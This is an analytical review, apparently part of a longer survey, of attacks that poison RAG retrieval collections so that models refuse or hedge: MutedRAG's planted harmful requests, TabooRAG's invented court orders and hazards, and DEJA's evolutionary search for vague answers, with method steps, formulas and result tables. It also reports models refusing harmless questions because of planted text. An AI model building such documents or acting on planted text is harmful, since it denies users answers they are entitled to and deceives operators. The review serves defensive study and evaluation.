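A model with safety training will normally refuse to help with violence or crime. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes MutedRAG, an attack that exploits this behaviour. The attacker plants documents containing plainly harmful requests so that the model refuses the entire input, including the user's harmless question. The paper took these requests from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models can be made to comply.

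Suo and colleagues note that a model may ignore a planted harmful request and answer the user from the other documents. They therefore surrounded the request with short passages that direct the model away from the user's question and present the planted request as the new question. This makes MutedRAG partly an instruction attack, although it contains no instruction to refuse.

In the black-box version, the attacker puts a copy of the target query at the front of the document and needs no access to the retriever or the generator. Suo and colleagues tested it with Contriever, five retrieved documents and eight language models. They removed every question that a clean system couldn't answer, which left 4,232 questions from HotpotQA, 2,995 from NQ and 6,070 from MS-MARCO. The table gives the percentage of these questions that the attack blocked.

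| Language model | HotpotQA | NQ | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 97.1 | 68.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama-2 13B | 90.9 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 95.4 | 47.5 | 44.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.7 | 41.1 | 43.4 |
| Vicuna 33B | 64.7 | 32.5 | 25.7 |
| Gemini | 91.4 | 51.6 | 48.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.7 | 68.6 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4 | 79.3 | 25.4 | 24.6 |

Suo and colleagues list one set of remaining questions per collection, not one per model, so some models may have failed on a few of these questions even without the attack.

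For comparison, the researchers followed the approach of Zou and colleagues and had GPT-4 write passages that lead to a refusal without containing a harmful request. On HotpotQA, these passages blocked 75.2% of questions with Llama-2 7B but only 1.6% with GPT-4.

MutedRAG succeeded far more often on HotpotQA than on NQ or MS-MARCO, and retrieval explains little of the gap. The planted text reached the top five results for every HotpotQA question, about 95% of NQ questions and 81% of MS-MARCO questions. When it reached the top five, GPT-4 failed on 79.3% of HotpotQA questions, 26.8% of NQ questions and 30.4% of MS-MARCO questions.

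One likely reason is that the genuine documents were less useful on HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from more than one source. The clean system had failed on 43% of the original HotpotQA questions, compared with 13% for each of the other datasets. Another possible reason is that Suo and colleagues planted all their texts in the collection together. Many HotpotQA questions closely resemble one another, so a search for one question could return texts planted for similar questions as well as its own.

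A test with a different retriever also suggests that the rest of the prompt matters. On HotpotQA with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate fell from 94.7% to 63.5% when the researchers replaced Contriever with a version fine-tuned on MS-MARCO. Both retrievers returned planted text for nearly every question, so the difference must have come from the other documents in the prompt or their order.

### Covering several questions with one text

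The black-box version needs one planted text per question, which becomes conspicuous when an attacker has thousands of targets. If the attacker has white-box access to the embedding model, MutedRAG can use fewer texts by grouping similar questions:

1. The attacker turns every target query into a vector and measures the similarity of each pair.
2. Starting with one query, the attacker groups it with all the others whose similarity to it is above a set threshold. The attacker then does the same with the queries that are left, so that each one belongs to a single group.
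3. The attacker takes a central query from each group and adjusts its wording to bring it closer, on average, to the whole group. A language model also scores the wording for how natural it sounds.
4. The attacker joins each adjusted query to a harmful request and plants the result.

Suppose three users ask who directed a film, who produced it and who wrote its music. The questions have similar vectors, so a passage whose vector is close to all three can rank in the top five each time. The attacker can use the same harmful request for all three questions because it is unrelated to the film.

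On HotpotQA, Suo and colleagues targeted 4,232 questions with 785 planted texts, or about 5.4 questions per text. The attack blocked 95.4% of the questions with Llama-2 7B and 78.9% with GPT-4, almost as many as when every question had its own text. With GPT-4, each planted text blocked about 4.3 questions on average.

The savings were smaller elsewhere. Suo and colleagues needed 1,467 texts for the 2,995 NQ questions and 2,490 for the 6,070 MS-MARCO questions, or between 2 and 2.5 questions per text. The texts reached the top five for only roughly 68% of the NQ questions and 43% of the MS-MARCO ones. With Llama-2 7B, the success rate on MS-MARCO fell from 58.4% with one text per question to 33.5%, although each planted text blocked slightly more questions on average, about 0.8 instead of 0.6.

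The threshold controls this trade-off. At 0.80, the HotpotQA questions formed 205 groups, and the central queries reached 2,801 questions before any adjustment, or 13.7 per text. At 1.00, there were 1,162 groups, which reached 3,932 questions, or 3.4 per text. Similarity is measured as a dot product, so a value of 1.00 doesn't mean that two questions are identical. Suo and colleagues chose 0.95.

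Grouping requires a list of questions in advance, while a trigger word also covers questions that the attacker never thought of. Both methods depend on the embedding model, and the transfer results in *Phantom* suggest that text prepared for the wrong model will usually not be retrieved. But many systems use freely available embedding models, so an attacker could plausibly guess the right one.

### Why the model has to treat the text as a request

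An order to refuse has no effect on a generator that uses its documents only as evidence, because the order is irrelevant to the user's question and the documents that answer the question are still available.

The same is true of MutedRAG, although less obviously. A news report or a court record can quote a request for help with a crime without making that request. The attack works only if the model treats the planted request as one it should respond to. Its safety training then leads it to refuse, which would be right if the user had made the request. The attack fails if the model keeps track of what the user asked, because that question is harmless.

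The redirecting text in MutedRAG supports this explanation, since Suo and colleagues added it to stop models from answering the original question. They also suggest that GPT-4 and Gemini resisted the attack better because these models gave more weight to the user's question. Newer models appear to be even better at separating the user's question from the planted text. When Li and colleagues repeated the attack on NQ, it blocked 74.8% of questions with Llama-3 8B but only 5.6% with GPT-5.2.

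BadRAG uses a privacy claim instead of an order. The attack works if the model believes the claim and applies its own rules on private information. The warning in SafeRAG works partly the same way, because it combines an order with a false claim about the other documents. A model trained to ignore commands in retrieved text may still accept such a claim, because its task in a RAG system is to take information from documents.

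## Invented legal and safety restrictions: TabooRAG

In a study first posted in March 2026 and revised in July, Li and colleagues built TabooRAG, an attack that plants false claims about the question itself. Each planted document describes an invented restriction or hazard connected with the subject of the question, which leads the model to refuse. The documents contain no instructions or harmful requests.

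In one TabooRAG example, a user asks a harmless question about someone's identity, and the blocker is a made-up record of a court order protecting that identity. The record contains no instructions for the model, but if the order were real, giving the name might break the law, so a cautious model has a reason to withhold it even when another document states it.

A model can protect itself from MutedRAG by keeping track of what the user asked, but this doesn't help against TabooRAG, because the invented risk comes from answering the user's own question. BadRAG worked similarly by claiming that all the retrieved material was private, but it used the same claim every time, while TabooRAG invents a separate restriction for each question.

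### Testing a document before planting it

Li and colleagues build each document using a surrogate, here a small imitation of a whole RAG system. In the main experiments, GPT-5.2 writes the documents, an OpenAI embedding model ranks them, and DeepSeek-V3.2 answers the questions. GPT-5.2 also judges whether each answer is a refusal.

The surrogate has no real corpus. Instead, the writing model makes up four competing documents, two that contain an answer to the question and two that are on topic but don't. The answers needn't be correct, because the documents only have to give the blocker some competition. The attacker then works through these steps:

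1. The writing model produces a candidate document.
2. The embedding model ranks the candidate against the four competitors. The candidate passes if fewer than three of them rank above it.
3. If the candidate passes, the surrogate model answers the question from all five documents, and the judge decides whether the reply is a refusal.
4. If the candidate fails either test, the writing model gets a record of the failure and tries again, up to 20 times. Questions that still have no working document get a second round of 20.
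5. The attacker plants the first document that passes both tests in the target system.

If $b$ is the candidate, $C$ the set of competitors and $G_s$ the surrogate model, the two tests are

$$\big|\{d \in C : \mathrm{sim}(E_s(q), E_s(d)) > \mathrm{sim}(E_s(q), E_s(b))\}\big| < 3 \quad \text{and} \quad G_s(q, C \cup \{b\}) \in Y_{\text{refusal}}$$

where $E_s$ is the surrogate's embedding model. These are the two conditions for a successful attack, applied to an imitation of the target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the competitors score 0.71, 0.68, 0.60 and 0.52 for similarity to the question. A candidate that scores 0.63 has two documents above it and passes. One that scores 0.55 has three above it and fails, so the attacker doesn't spend a model call on generating a reply. Ranking comes first because it is much faster.

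The attacker also records which general approaches have worked and looks up those that worked on similar questions. With this record, the attacker found a document that worked on the surrogate for 98.0% of NQ questions, up from 73.5%, and the average number of attempts fell from 18.8 to 7.3.

The record mattered even more on the target, where removing it cut the success rate on GPT-5.2 from 76.3% to 46.3%. Each run started with an empty record and worked through 200 questions, so the study's main results describe an attacker who learns while attacking many questions. An attacker with only one question to block and no earlier attempts to draw on would probably do worse.

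### Results on nine models

Li and colleagues sampled 200 questions each from NQ, MS-MARCO and HotpotQA. The target system used Contriever and passed the top five documents to one of nine language models. All the models except Llama-3-8B date from 2025 or 2026. As in the first jamming study, they excluded the questions that each model failed to answer without an attack. They repeated every experiment five times and reported the averages. TabooRAG's results varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

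Most of the questions had nothing to do with danger or the law. GPT-5.2 classified 508 of the 600 as far from any sensitive topic and the other 92 as harmless but close to one. Of those 92, 64 came from MS-MARCO, which includes many searches about health. Li and colleagues don't give separate success rates for the two groups, but NQ and HotpotQA contain too few questions near a sensitive topic to explain the results on those datasets.

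On GPT-5.2, TabooRAG blocked 76.3% of the answerable questions from NQ, 68.5% from MS-MARCO and 94.5% from HotpotQA. Its blocking rate averaged 66.2% across all models and collections and was lowest, at 46.0%, for Qwen3-32B on MS-MARCO.

The researchers ran the earlier attacks on the same questions and models, so these results are more directly comparable than those in the original papers. The table gives the percentage of answerable NQ questions that each attack blocked. "SafeRAG warning" is the order that Liang and colleagues disguised as a safety notice.

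| Language model | MutedRAG | Optimised jamming | SafeRAG warning | TabooRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.8 | 63.7 | 40.8 | 61.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 8.7 | 49.4 | 38.4 | 69.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.7 | 21.9 | 43.1 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 26.8 | 41.1 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.1 | 29.8 | 38.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 15.2 | 25.3 | 35.2 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.5 | 29.7 | 37.6 | 81.2 |
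| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4 | 27.6 | 35.0 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.6 | 21.5 | 25.0 | 76.3 |

MutedRAG still works well on Llama-3-8B, where it beat TabooRAG on MS-MARCO (68.5% against 53.0%), but it blocked fewer than 20% of the NQ questions on every newer model. Optimised jamming did somewhat better on those models, but it had an advantage over the other attacks because it could query the target system thousands of times while building each document.

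TabooRAG's highest rate on NQ was on DeepSeek-V3.2. The attacker had built the documents on that model, so this figure doesn't measure how well they work on other models.

On HotpotQA, by contrast, the most effective attack was the SafeRAG warning, a fixed template that can be filled in without any model calls. It blocked more questions than TabooRAG on eight of the nine models, averaging about 95% against 73%. The exception was GPT-5.2, where the warning blocked 87.7% and TabooRAG blocked 94.5%. These figures come from a system with no filter for injected instructions, and such a filter would catch most copies of the warning.

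### Separating retrieval from blocking

Measuring retrieval and blocking separately helps explain the warning's uneven results. Li and colleagues report the retrieval rate for the questions GPT-5.2 can answer. Dividing the success rate by this retrieval rate gives the chance that a retrieved document blocks the answer.

Each cell below gives three percentages for GPT-5.2: the retrieval rate, the success rate, and the success rate among questions where the document reached the model.

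| Attack | NQ | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MutedRAG | 94.4 / 5.6 / 5.9 | 81.7 / 2.0 / 2.4 | 100 / 4.6 / 4.6 |
| Optimised jamming | 96.3 / 21.5 / 22.3 | 89.5 / 19.5 / 21.8 | 98.5 / 25.2 / 25.6 |
| SafeRAG warning | 36.1 / 25.0 / 69.2 | 16.3 / 8.5 / 52.0 | 100 / 87.7 / 87.7 |
| TabooRAG | 82.4 / 76.3 / 92.6 | 70.6 / 68.5 / 97.0 | 100 / 94.5 / 94.5 |

On NQ, the warning and optimised jamming had similar overall success rates (25.0% and 21.5%). The optimised document nearly always reached GPT-5.2 but blocked the answer only about 22% of the time. The warning reached the model for just over a third of the questions and blocked the answer in about 69% of those cases.

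The warning surrounds the question with text about distorted evidence and safety, which probably moves the warning's vector away from the question's. HotpotQA questions tend to be longer, so they make up more of the warning, which may be why the retriever returned it every time on that collection.

MutedRAG's documents, by contrast, were easy to retrieve but almost never affected GPT-5.2. When Suo and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-4, it blocked 79.3% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 4.6% here. Planted text reached the top five for every HotpotQA question in both studies, so retrieval can't explain the drop. The newer model is probably the main reason, although Suo and colleagues may also have had several planted texts in the same prompt.

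The retriever returned TabooRAG's documents less often than those of MutedRAG or optimised jamming, both of which add only a short text to an exact copy of the question. But once a TabooRAG document reached GPT-5.2, it blocked the answer at least 92% of the time on all three collections. When the attack failed on NQ and MS-MARCO, it was therefore usually because the retriever had not returned the document.

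In tests of other retrieval methods, the success rate mostly rose and fell with the retrieval rate. When Li and colleagues added keyword matching to the vector search on MS-MARCO, the retrieval rate rose from 70.6% to 90.8% and the success rate from 68.5% to 86.9%. Without keyword matching, BGE-Reranker, one of the two rerankers they tried, reduced retrieval to 57.5% and success to 54.9%.

On HotpotQA, however, the success rate fell from 94.5% to 70.8% with the same reranker, even though the blocker still reached the model for 96.9% of the questions. The reranker may have brought in better evidence or changed the order of the documents.

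### When the genuine answer is also in the prompt

Li and colleagues tested whether the attack works by pushing the genuine answer out of the prompt. On NQ, they added every answer document that the retriever had missed. TabooRAG's success rate hardly changed on GPT-5.2, going from 76.3% to 77.8%, and fell by between 3 and 12 percentage points on the other eight models. The attack evidently doesn't depend on hiding the answer, since models usually withheld it even when the prompt contained it.

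The extra documents also barely changed the success rate of the SafeRAG warning on GPT-5.2 (from 25.0% to 23.1%), but they cut the success rate of optimised jamming by about half, from 21.5% to 10.2%. This fits the evidence from the first jamming study that optimised text stops working when the rest of the prompt changes.

Changing the operator's instructions had a similar effect. On GPT-5.2, the success rate of optimised jamming fell to 9.3% with a general set of instructions and 3.7% with a security-focused set, while TabooRAG's stayed at 77.8% with both. With the security-focused set, TabooRAG's success rate rose from 61.6% to 81.0% on Llama-3-8B but fell from 69.3% to 56.8% on Qwen3.5-35B.

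These results weaken an assumption of the original jamming attack, that the attacker knows or can reproduce the conditions under which the victim will ask the question. A TabooRAG document seems to work under a fairly wide range of conditions, probably because the model reacts to the text's meaning rather than to a particular sequence of tokens.

### Moving from one model to another

In the first jamming study, documents built on one model had success rates of at most 19% against other models. Li and colleagues ran the same test on TabooRAG. They built documents for the NQ questions on each of the nine models and planted them in systems that used the other eight. Success rates ranged from 42.3% to 85.2%.

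Documents built on Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, blocked 83.3% of the questions put to GPT-5.2, compared with 76.3% for documents built on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 90.7% for those built on GPT-5.2 itself. This is surprising because the other attacks block Llama-3-8B so easily that documents built on it might be expected to be weak. Documents built on GPT-5.2 blocked 53.4% to 68.0% of the questions on the other models, so a stronger surrogate model doesn't necessarily produce documents that work better across models.

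Li and colleagues attribute the transfer to an overlap in the risks that different developers train their models to avoid, which they call alignment homogeneity. Keeping the choice of model secret therefore gives an operator little protection.

The surrogate's embedding model also made little difference. In a separate test on NQ, in which the open model Qwen3-32B wrote the documents, the target retriever returned 85.2% of those built with its own embedding model and 83.3% of those built with a different one. The token strings in *Phantom* seldom worked with a different embedding model, probably because they exploit the details of one model's vectors, while a readable passage on the question's subject tends to rank high with any reasonable retriever.

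### What the attack costs

Li and colleagues report an average of nine model calls and about 17,000 tokens per document, compared with 3,913 calls and 3.5 million tokens for optimised jamming. MutedRAG and the SafeRAG warning need no model calls, because the attacker only fills in a template.

The nine calls probably exclude the surrogate's replies and the judge's verdicts. At an average of 7.3 attempts per question, one writing call per attempt plus two preparation calls already comes to about nine. If every attempt also needed one surrogate call and one judge call, the total would be about 24, still less than 1% of the calls for optimised jamming.

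TabooRAG sends none of its calls to the target system, so the operator sees no repeated questions or edits, only one new document that reads like ordinary prose.

The attack also works without a top model writing the documents. When Qwen3-32B wrote them, the average success rate on NQ over the eight models other than GPT-5.2 was about 66%, compared with 67% when GPT-5.2 wrote them. Success rates for individual models rose or fell by up to 19 points.

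### Limits of the comparison

In the main experiments, GPT-5.2 wrote the documents, judged the replies and was one of the targets. It may be unusually good at writing text that makes GPT-5.2 refuse. When Qwen3-32B wrote the documents, the success rates on GPT-5.2 fell to 60.2% on NQ, 56.2% on MS-MARCO and 69.2% on HotpotQA. The first two are still far above the rates for the SafeRAG warning, but on HotpotQA the warning would have the higher success rate, even on GPT-5.2.

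The judge is a smaller concern because its error rates were low in the manual check. But that check covered only replies to TabooRAG, so the judge's accuracy on the other attacks is less certain.

Some of the percentages also cover few questions. The retrieval rates imply that, without an attack, GPT-5.2 answered only 108 of the 200 NQ questions, 153 of the MS-MARCO questions and 65 of the HotpotQA questions. TabooRAG's lead over the warning on HotpotQA is therefore about four questions. When the warning reached the model, it blocked 52% of MS-MARCO questions, but that figure is based on about 25 cases. The gap between TabooRAG and MutedRAG on GPT-5.2 is much too large to be due to small samples.

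The success rate also counts both safety refusals and replies of "I don't know". Li and colleagues concluded that most of the 212 "I don't know" replies they examined were really protective refusals, but they don't say which model produced them. If it was GPT-5.2, those replies would account for about 85% of the questions TabooRAG blocked on that model, and an operator who watched only for explicit safety refusals would miss most of them.

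*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a study of how retrieval affects the safety of models' answers, does count the two kinds of reply separately, recording whether a model declined for safety reasons or for lack of information. In one example, a model from Microsoft's Phi family flatly refused a question about a violent method described in a text. When it received unrelated documents about gardening, it said instead that they contained no information on the subject. The question was just as harmful both times, so the documents alone changed the reason the model gave. With a merged count, researchers don't have to guess the real reason behind each reply, but they can't tell how many users would see a safety refusal and how many would see an apparent gap in the collection.

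The study is a preprint, and Li and colleagues also built and ran the competing attacks themselves. Researchers who test their own method against others have an incentive to tune it more carefully. Still, the earlier attacks seem to work properly in this study. On Llama-3-8B, optimised jamming blocked 63.7% of the NQ questions, close to the 73% that the first jamming study reported for Llama-3.1 with the same retriever and the same kind of target refusal. MutedRAG also worked well on Llama-3-8B, so a faulty copy of the attack probably doesn't explain its failure on newer models.

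The nine models leave out some major families, including Claude and Gemini. *The Injection Paradox*, a study of product recommendations by RAG systems, found that model families can react differently to the same kind of injection. Claude Opus 4.6 placed a brand among its top two recommendations in 54% of trials, but in none of 50 trials after the researchers injected an instruction into one of the brand's four documents. The same kind of injection made the GPT models they tested recommend the brand more often. The researchers injected instructions, not invented restrictions, so the result doesn't show whether Claude would be more or less vulnerable to TabooRAG.

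The researchers also tested only English questions from public benchmarks, and they put the documents directly into their own copies of the collections. On a wiki or a review site, moderators or the people named in an invented court order might notice the document and have it removed. The study doesn't measure how long a false document would stay up. That matters more for this attack than for a one-off falsehood because the document must still be there when someone asks the question.

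## Manufactured doubt: answers that say nothing

A TabooRAG document usually produces a refusal or an "I don't know", which anyone can recognise as a non-answer. An operator can count these replies and investigate if the number rises. Zhang and colleagues' Deceptive Evolutionary Jamming Attack (DEJA) produces very few of them. Its planted document makes the model discuss a question without settling it.

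They call the result a soft failure, which they define as a fluent, on-topic reply that doesn't commit to an answer. The "Hotel California" reply described earlier is an example, because it discussed the song without giving its origin.

In another example, the clean system was asked where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place and answered Bass Lake, California. After the attack, the system named Bass Lake and two other lakes, claimed that conflicting records made it hard to be definite, and advised the user to consult several sources. The reply still includes the right answer, but the user can't tell which of the three lakes it is.

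An answer that stays on topic helps hide the attack. *Confundo* (2026) describes an attack that can make a model answer a question about folding a quilt with something irrelevant, which a user would notice immediately. Zhang and colleagues argue that users will blame a soft failure on gaps in the collection, so nobody will look for an attacker. That seems likely, but they didn't test it on users.

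### Scoring how much an answer helps

An attacker who wants a vague answer needs a way to measure vagueness. Zhang and colleagues use an Answer Utility Score, which a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) assigns to each reply. The judge considers whether the reply resolves the question, how specific its facts are, and how much of the text is new information and not padding. The scale runs from 1 to 5:

| Score | Kind of reply |
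|---|---|
| 5.0 | Answers the question accurately and concisely |
| 4.0–4.9 | Answers the question but is slightly wordy |
| 3.6–3.9 | Gives relevant background but lacks precision or leaves out important details |
| 2.0–3.5 | Soft failure: fluent and on topic, but avoids the key facts |
| 1.0–1.9 | Hard failure: refuses or reports insufficient information |

The clean answer about *The Great Outdoors* scored 5.0 and the poisoned one scored 2.8. Hard failures include both refusals and abstentions, so the score doesn't distinguish between them.

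### Searching for the middle of the scale

A DEJA document starts with a copy of the target query, followed by an opening passage and a main text that casts doubt on the answer. The opening passage uses vocabulary related to the question, which helps the document rank high, and leads gradually into the doubt. Zhang and colleagues found that an abrupt change of subject made open refusals more likely.

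The attacker uses GPT-4.1 mini to write the document as well as to score the replies. The process has five steps:

1. The helper model picks one of six general ways to make the question look unsettled. For example, the document might claim that sources conflict, that the matter is one of opinion, or that the answer depends on details the user hasn't given.
2. It writes the opening passage and several versions of the main text.
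3. The attacker collects the target model's reply to each version, and the judge scores it.
4. The attacker keeps the versions whose replies scored closest to 3.0. The helper model then revises or combines them to produce new versions.
5. The attacker repeats the last two steps until a reply scores within 0.1 of 3.0, or for at most ten rounds.

This is an evolutionary search, in which the better candidates survive each round and become the basis for the next. If a reply has the score $u$, the fitness of the version that produced it is

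$$F = \frac{1}{D(u) + 0.01}, \qquad D(u) = \begin{cases} 1.5\,|u - 3| & \text{if } u > 3.5 \\ |u - 3| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose three versions produce replies that score 2.0, 2.6 and 4.0. Their fitness values are about 0.99, 2.44 and 0.66, so the second version does best. The scores 2.0 and 4.0 are equally far from the target, but the formula penalises 4.0 more heavily because that reply still helps the user.

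Shafran and colleagues steered their search towards a refusal, while DEJA's search moves away from refusals as well as from useful answers.

It also needs far fewer replies than optimised jamming, which takes about 5,000 per document. With Llama-2 7B as the target, the search took an average of 3.1 to 4.6 rounds, depending on the dataset, with 5 to 10 candidates per round, or roughly 15 to 46 replies per document.

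### Results on three older models

Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 questions each from NQ, HotpotQA and FiQA, a set of financial questions. They kept a question only if the clean system's answer scored at least 4.0, which left 67 to 95 questions for each pairing of model and dataset with the GTR-base retriever. The system normally retrieved five documents, but they raised this to six during the attack so that the planted document didn't push out a genuine one.

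They compared DEJA with three other attacks, all adapted to cause soft failures. The first was a planted instruction to be evasive. The second was a passage that a language model wrote in a single attempt, based on the method of Zou and colleagues. The third started from such a passage and applied the search from the first jamming study. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of soft failures followed by the percentage of hard failures, averaged over three runs.

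| Dataset and attack | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NQ** | | | |
| Planted instruction | 42 / 30 | 39 / 34 | 71 / 3 |
| Single-attempt passage | 65 / 6 | 37 / 8 | 40 / 1 |
| Optimised jamming | 39 / 33 | 39 / 13 | 34 / 5 |
| DEJA | 92 / 1 | 88 / 2 | 82 / 0 |
| **FiQA** | | | |
| Planted instruction | 68 / 23 | 79 / 12 | 89 / 2 |
| Single-attempt passage | 81 / 5 | 84 / 1 | 69 / 0 |
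| Optimised jamming | 76 / 14 | 77 / 9 | 68 / 5 |
| DEJA | 98 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 94 / 0 |
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| Planted instruction | 16 / 79 | 26 / 71 | 73 / 26 |
| Single-attempt passage | 29 / 39 | 27 / 51 | 35 / 14 |
| Optimised jamming | 27 / 38 | 27 / 51 | 26 / 42 |
| DEJA | 80 / 14 | 82 / 14 | 82 / 4 |

DEJA's soft-failure rates on NQ were 92.3%, 88.2% and 81.8%. Its hard-failure rate stayed below 15% on every model and dataset. Results with the Contriever retriever were similar.

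DEJA had the highest soft-failure rate in every case, but it didn't always prevent the most answers. On HotpotQA, the planted instruction caused at least as many total failures as DEJA on all three models. With Llama-2 7B, about 95% of questions failed with the instruction and 94% with DEJA. The main difference was that most of the instruction's failures on the two Llama-2 models were open. An attacker would therefore benefit from DEJA on these questions mainly by avoiding attention, since it doesn't withhold more answers.

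The figures for optimised jamming are probably not comparable with the rest, because they seem to cover all 100 questions, including those the clean system had already failed. On NQ, the clean system did not adequately answer 31, 10 and 5 questions on the three models, and optimised jamming then had 33, 13 and 5 hard failures. Many of these questions had probably failed before the attack. If all 39 soft failures on Llama-2 7B came from the 69 questions that the clean system answered adequately, the rate would be 57% instead of 39%, still well below DEJA's 92%.

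Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered, using Llama-2 7B and 78 HotpotQA questions. The complete attack caused soft failures on 80.8% of the questions. Without the search, the rate was 73.1%, a difference of only six questions. Without the opening passage, it was 70.5%, and hard failures rose from 12.8% to 24.4%. The soft failure rate was lowest, at 67.9%, when the attack used a fixed approach instead of choosing one to suit the question.

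The single-attempt passage, which had neither the search nor the special opening, caused soft failures on only 29% of the questions. So either the search or the opening may be enough for a fairly strong attack. The comparison isn't exact, because the helper model wrote the single-attempt passage from different instructions.

### Why counting refusals misses the attack

A list of refusal phrases or a trained refusal classifier is unlikely to flag a reply that discusses three possible lakes. The JailbreakBench classifiers that Zhang and colleagues ran on the replies detected almost no refusals for any model or dataset.

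However, the judge model classed up to 14% of DEJA's HotpotQA replies as hard failures, so the classifiers must also have missed many replies that openly failed to answer. They presumably missed these because JailbreakBench is designed to test responses to harmful requests, not to find replies that report missing information. The near-zero count is therefore weaker evidence of stealth than it seems.

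The success rate from the first jamming study would also exclude soft failures. An uncertain answer counts as an answer under that measure, so the reply about *The Great Outdoors* would be a failed attack.

Checking for the correct answer doesn't solve the problem either, because that reply contains "Bass Lake". Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found a similar flaw in tests of attacks that plant false answers. They reviewed 20 replies that included the attacker's answer only after they added a defence. The attack had succeeded in only six. In the other 14, the model mentioned the false answer but questioned or rejected the evidence for it.

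Attacks meant to plant a falsehood can also produce hedged answers. *PURPOSE* (2026) reports that its attack on a system in which several agents debate the evidence mainly produced hedging and did less to suppress the correct answer. No attack tested on that system lowered accuracy by more than 6 percentage points on average. An operator who tracked only accuracy would see a small problem, even if many correct answers had become much less useful.

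To detect soft failures, an operator has to measure whether replies resolve the question. A practical way is to ask the system the same questions at regular intervals and compare the new answers with the old ones. A reply that used to name one place and now names three would stand out, even though each looks normal alone.

### The same model guides the search and grades the results

GPT-4.1 mini scores the replies both during the search and in the final results. The search looks for documents whose replies score close to 3.0. If the model sometimes gives a useful answer a low score, the search will tend to select documents that cause this mistake, and the measured success rate will be too high.

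Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, show how large such an effect can be in search engines. They reordered competing systems' results with a model-based evaluator, then graded the new order with the same evaluator. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, but only 0.68 to 0.72 when humans assessed them. Human assessors also found that the reordering improved the results, but the evaluator's scores exaggerated the improvement.

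Something similar may have happened with DEJA, though on a smaller scale. Zhang and colleagues had four models grade the attack on NQ with Llama-2 7B. The soft-failure rate was highest with GPT-4.1 mini as judge, at 90.9%, followed by Qwen3-235B (89.4%), Llama-3-70B (83.7%) and GPT-4.1 (80.8%). The choice of judge can change the result by about ten percentage points, but the attack usually worked under all four.

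Human grading also supports the score. Four graduate students with experience in language processing used the same scale to grade 50 replies from each dataset, without knowing which documents came from an attacker. They found soft-failure rates of 96.5% on NQ, 94.5% on FiQA and 91.8% on HotpotQA, compared with the judge's 94%, 96% and 90% for the same replies. Individual scores also agreed fairly well, with correlations of about 0.8.

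This makes it unlikely that the high success rates are just an error by GPT-4.1 mini. But the judge classed all but two or three of the 50 replies from each dataset as soft or hard failures, so the sample contained hardly any useful answers. The check shows that people agree when the judge calls a poisoned reply empty, but it provides much less evidence about how often the judge would call an ordinary answer empty.

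Some apparent soft failures may have nothing to do with the attack. In one test on HotpotQA, Zhang and colleagues left out the copy of the question and the opening passage. The planted document reached the top five for only 68.5% of the questions, yet 82.1% of the replies were soft or hard failures. So for about 11 of the 78 questions, the system failed without the document in the top five. Some of these documents may have ranked sixth, in which case the model would still have received them. Otherwise, the clean system probably answered well when the researchers selected the questions, but the next time it gave a worse answer or one that got a lower score.

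The researchers could settle this with a control, adding a harmless document to the collection, rerunning the same questions and counting the replies that score between 2.0 and 3.5. Dahal and Xiong use a related design for planted falsehoods, grading clean and poisoned answers to the same question by the same rule. Zhang and colleagues report no such baseline for soft failures. The baseline would probably be low for factual questions, because the differences between attacks are so large on NQ, but it could be higher for questions that call for advice.

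### Financial questions may be easy targets

The three adapted attacks caused soft failures on 68% to 89% of the financial questions in FiQA, while most of their rates on NQ were below 50%. DEJA still did better on FiQA, but its lead was much smaller than on NQ. On Mistral, it was only five percentage points ahead of the planted instruction.

This may be because good answers to these questions are already cautious. If someone asks whether to pay off a mortgage early, a sensible reply will mention interest rates, taxes and their savings. One of DEJA's six approaches is to claim that the answer depends on the user's circumstances, which is often true of financial advice. A reply that says it depends could score lower than a confident recommendation and still be better advice.

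The selection of questions is some evidence against this explanation. With GTR-base, between 87 and 95 of the 100 clean answers to financial questions scored at least 4.0, so most of them weren't vague by the judge's standard. But 4.0 is only half a point above the soft-failure range. If many clean answers scored close to that range, a few extra warnings would be enough to move them into it. Zhang and colleagues don't report average scores for the clean answers, which would show whether this happened.

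The NQ results are therefore better evidence that the attack works. Most NQ questions have a definite answer, such as a place or a name, so a reply that omits it has clearly failed.

### Commercial and newer models

The three main target models date from 2023. To test whether the documents work on other models, Zhang and colleagues built them on one model and planted them in systems that used another. Among the three older models, soft-failure rates ranged from 86.8% to 92.3%. The table shows the rates on three commercial models, first for documents built on the older models and then for documents built on the commercial model itself.

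| Target model | Built on an older model | Built on the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65–67% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71–73% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45–49% | 58% |

These rates are far higher than those for optimised jamming on unfamiliar models, probably for the same reasons that TabooRAG's documents transfer well.

But the transfer rates probably overstate the attack's effect. Zhang and colleagues don't name the dataset they used for this test, but the percentages for documents built on Llama-2 7B correspond to whole numbers out of 91. That is the number of FiQA questions in the Contriever results, and neither of the other datasets matches it. If the test did use FiQA, the rates come from financial questions, where even simple attacks do well.

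The denominators also suggest that the researchers chose the questions based on the clean answers of the model used to build the document, rather than the target's. If so, a question could count as a success even if GPT-4.1 mini had answered it vaguely before the attack. Shafran and colleagues avoided this in their transfer test by counting only questions that both models had answered.

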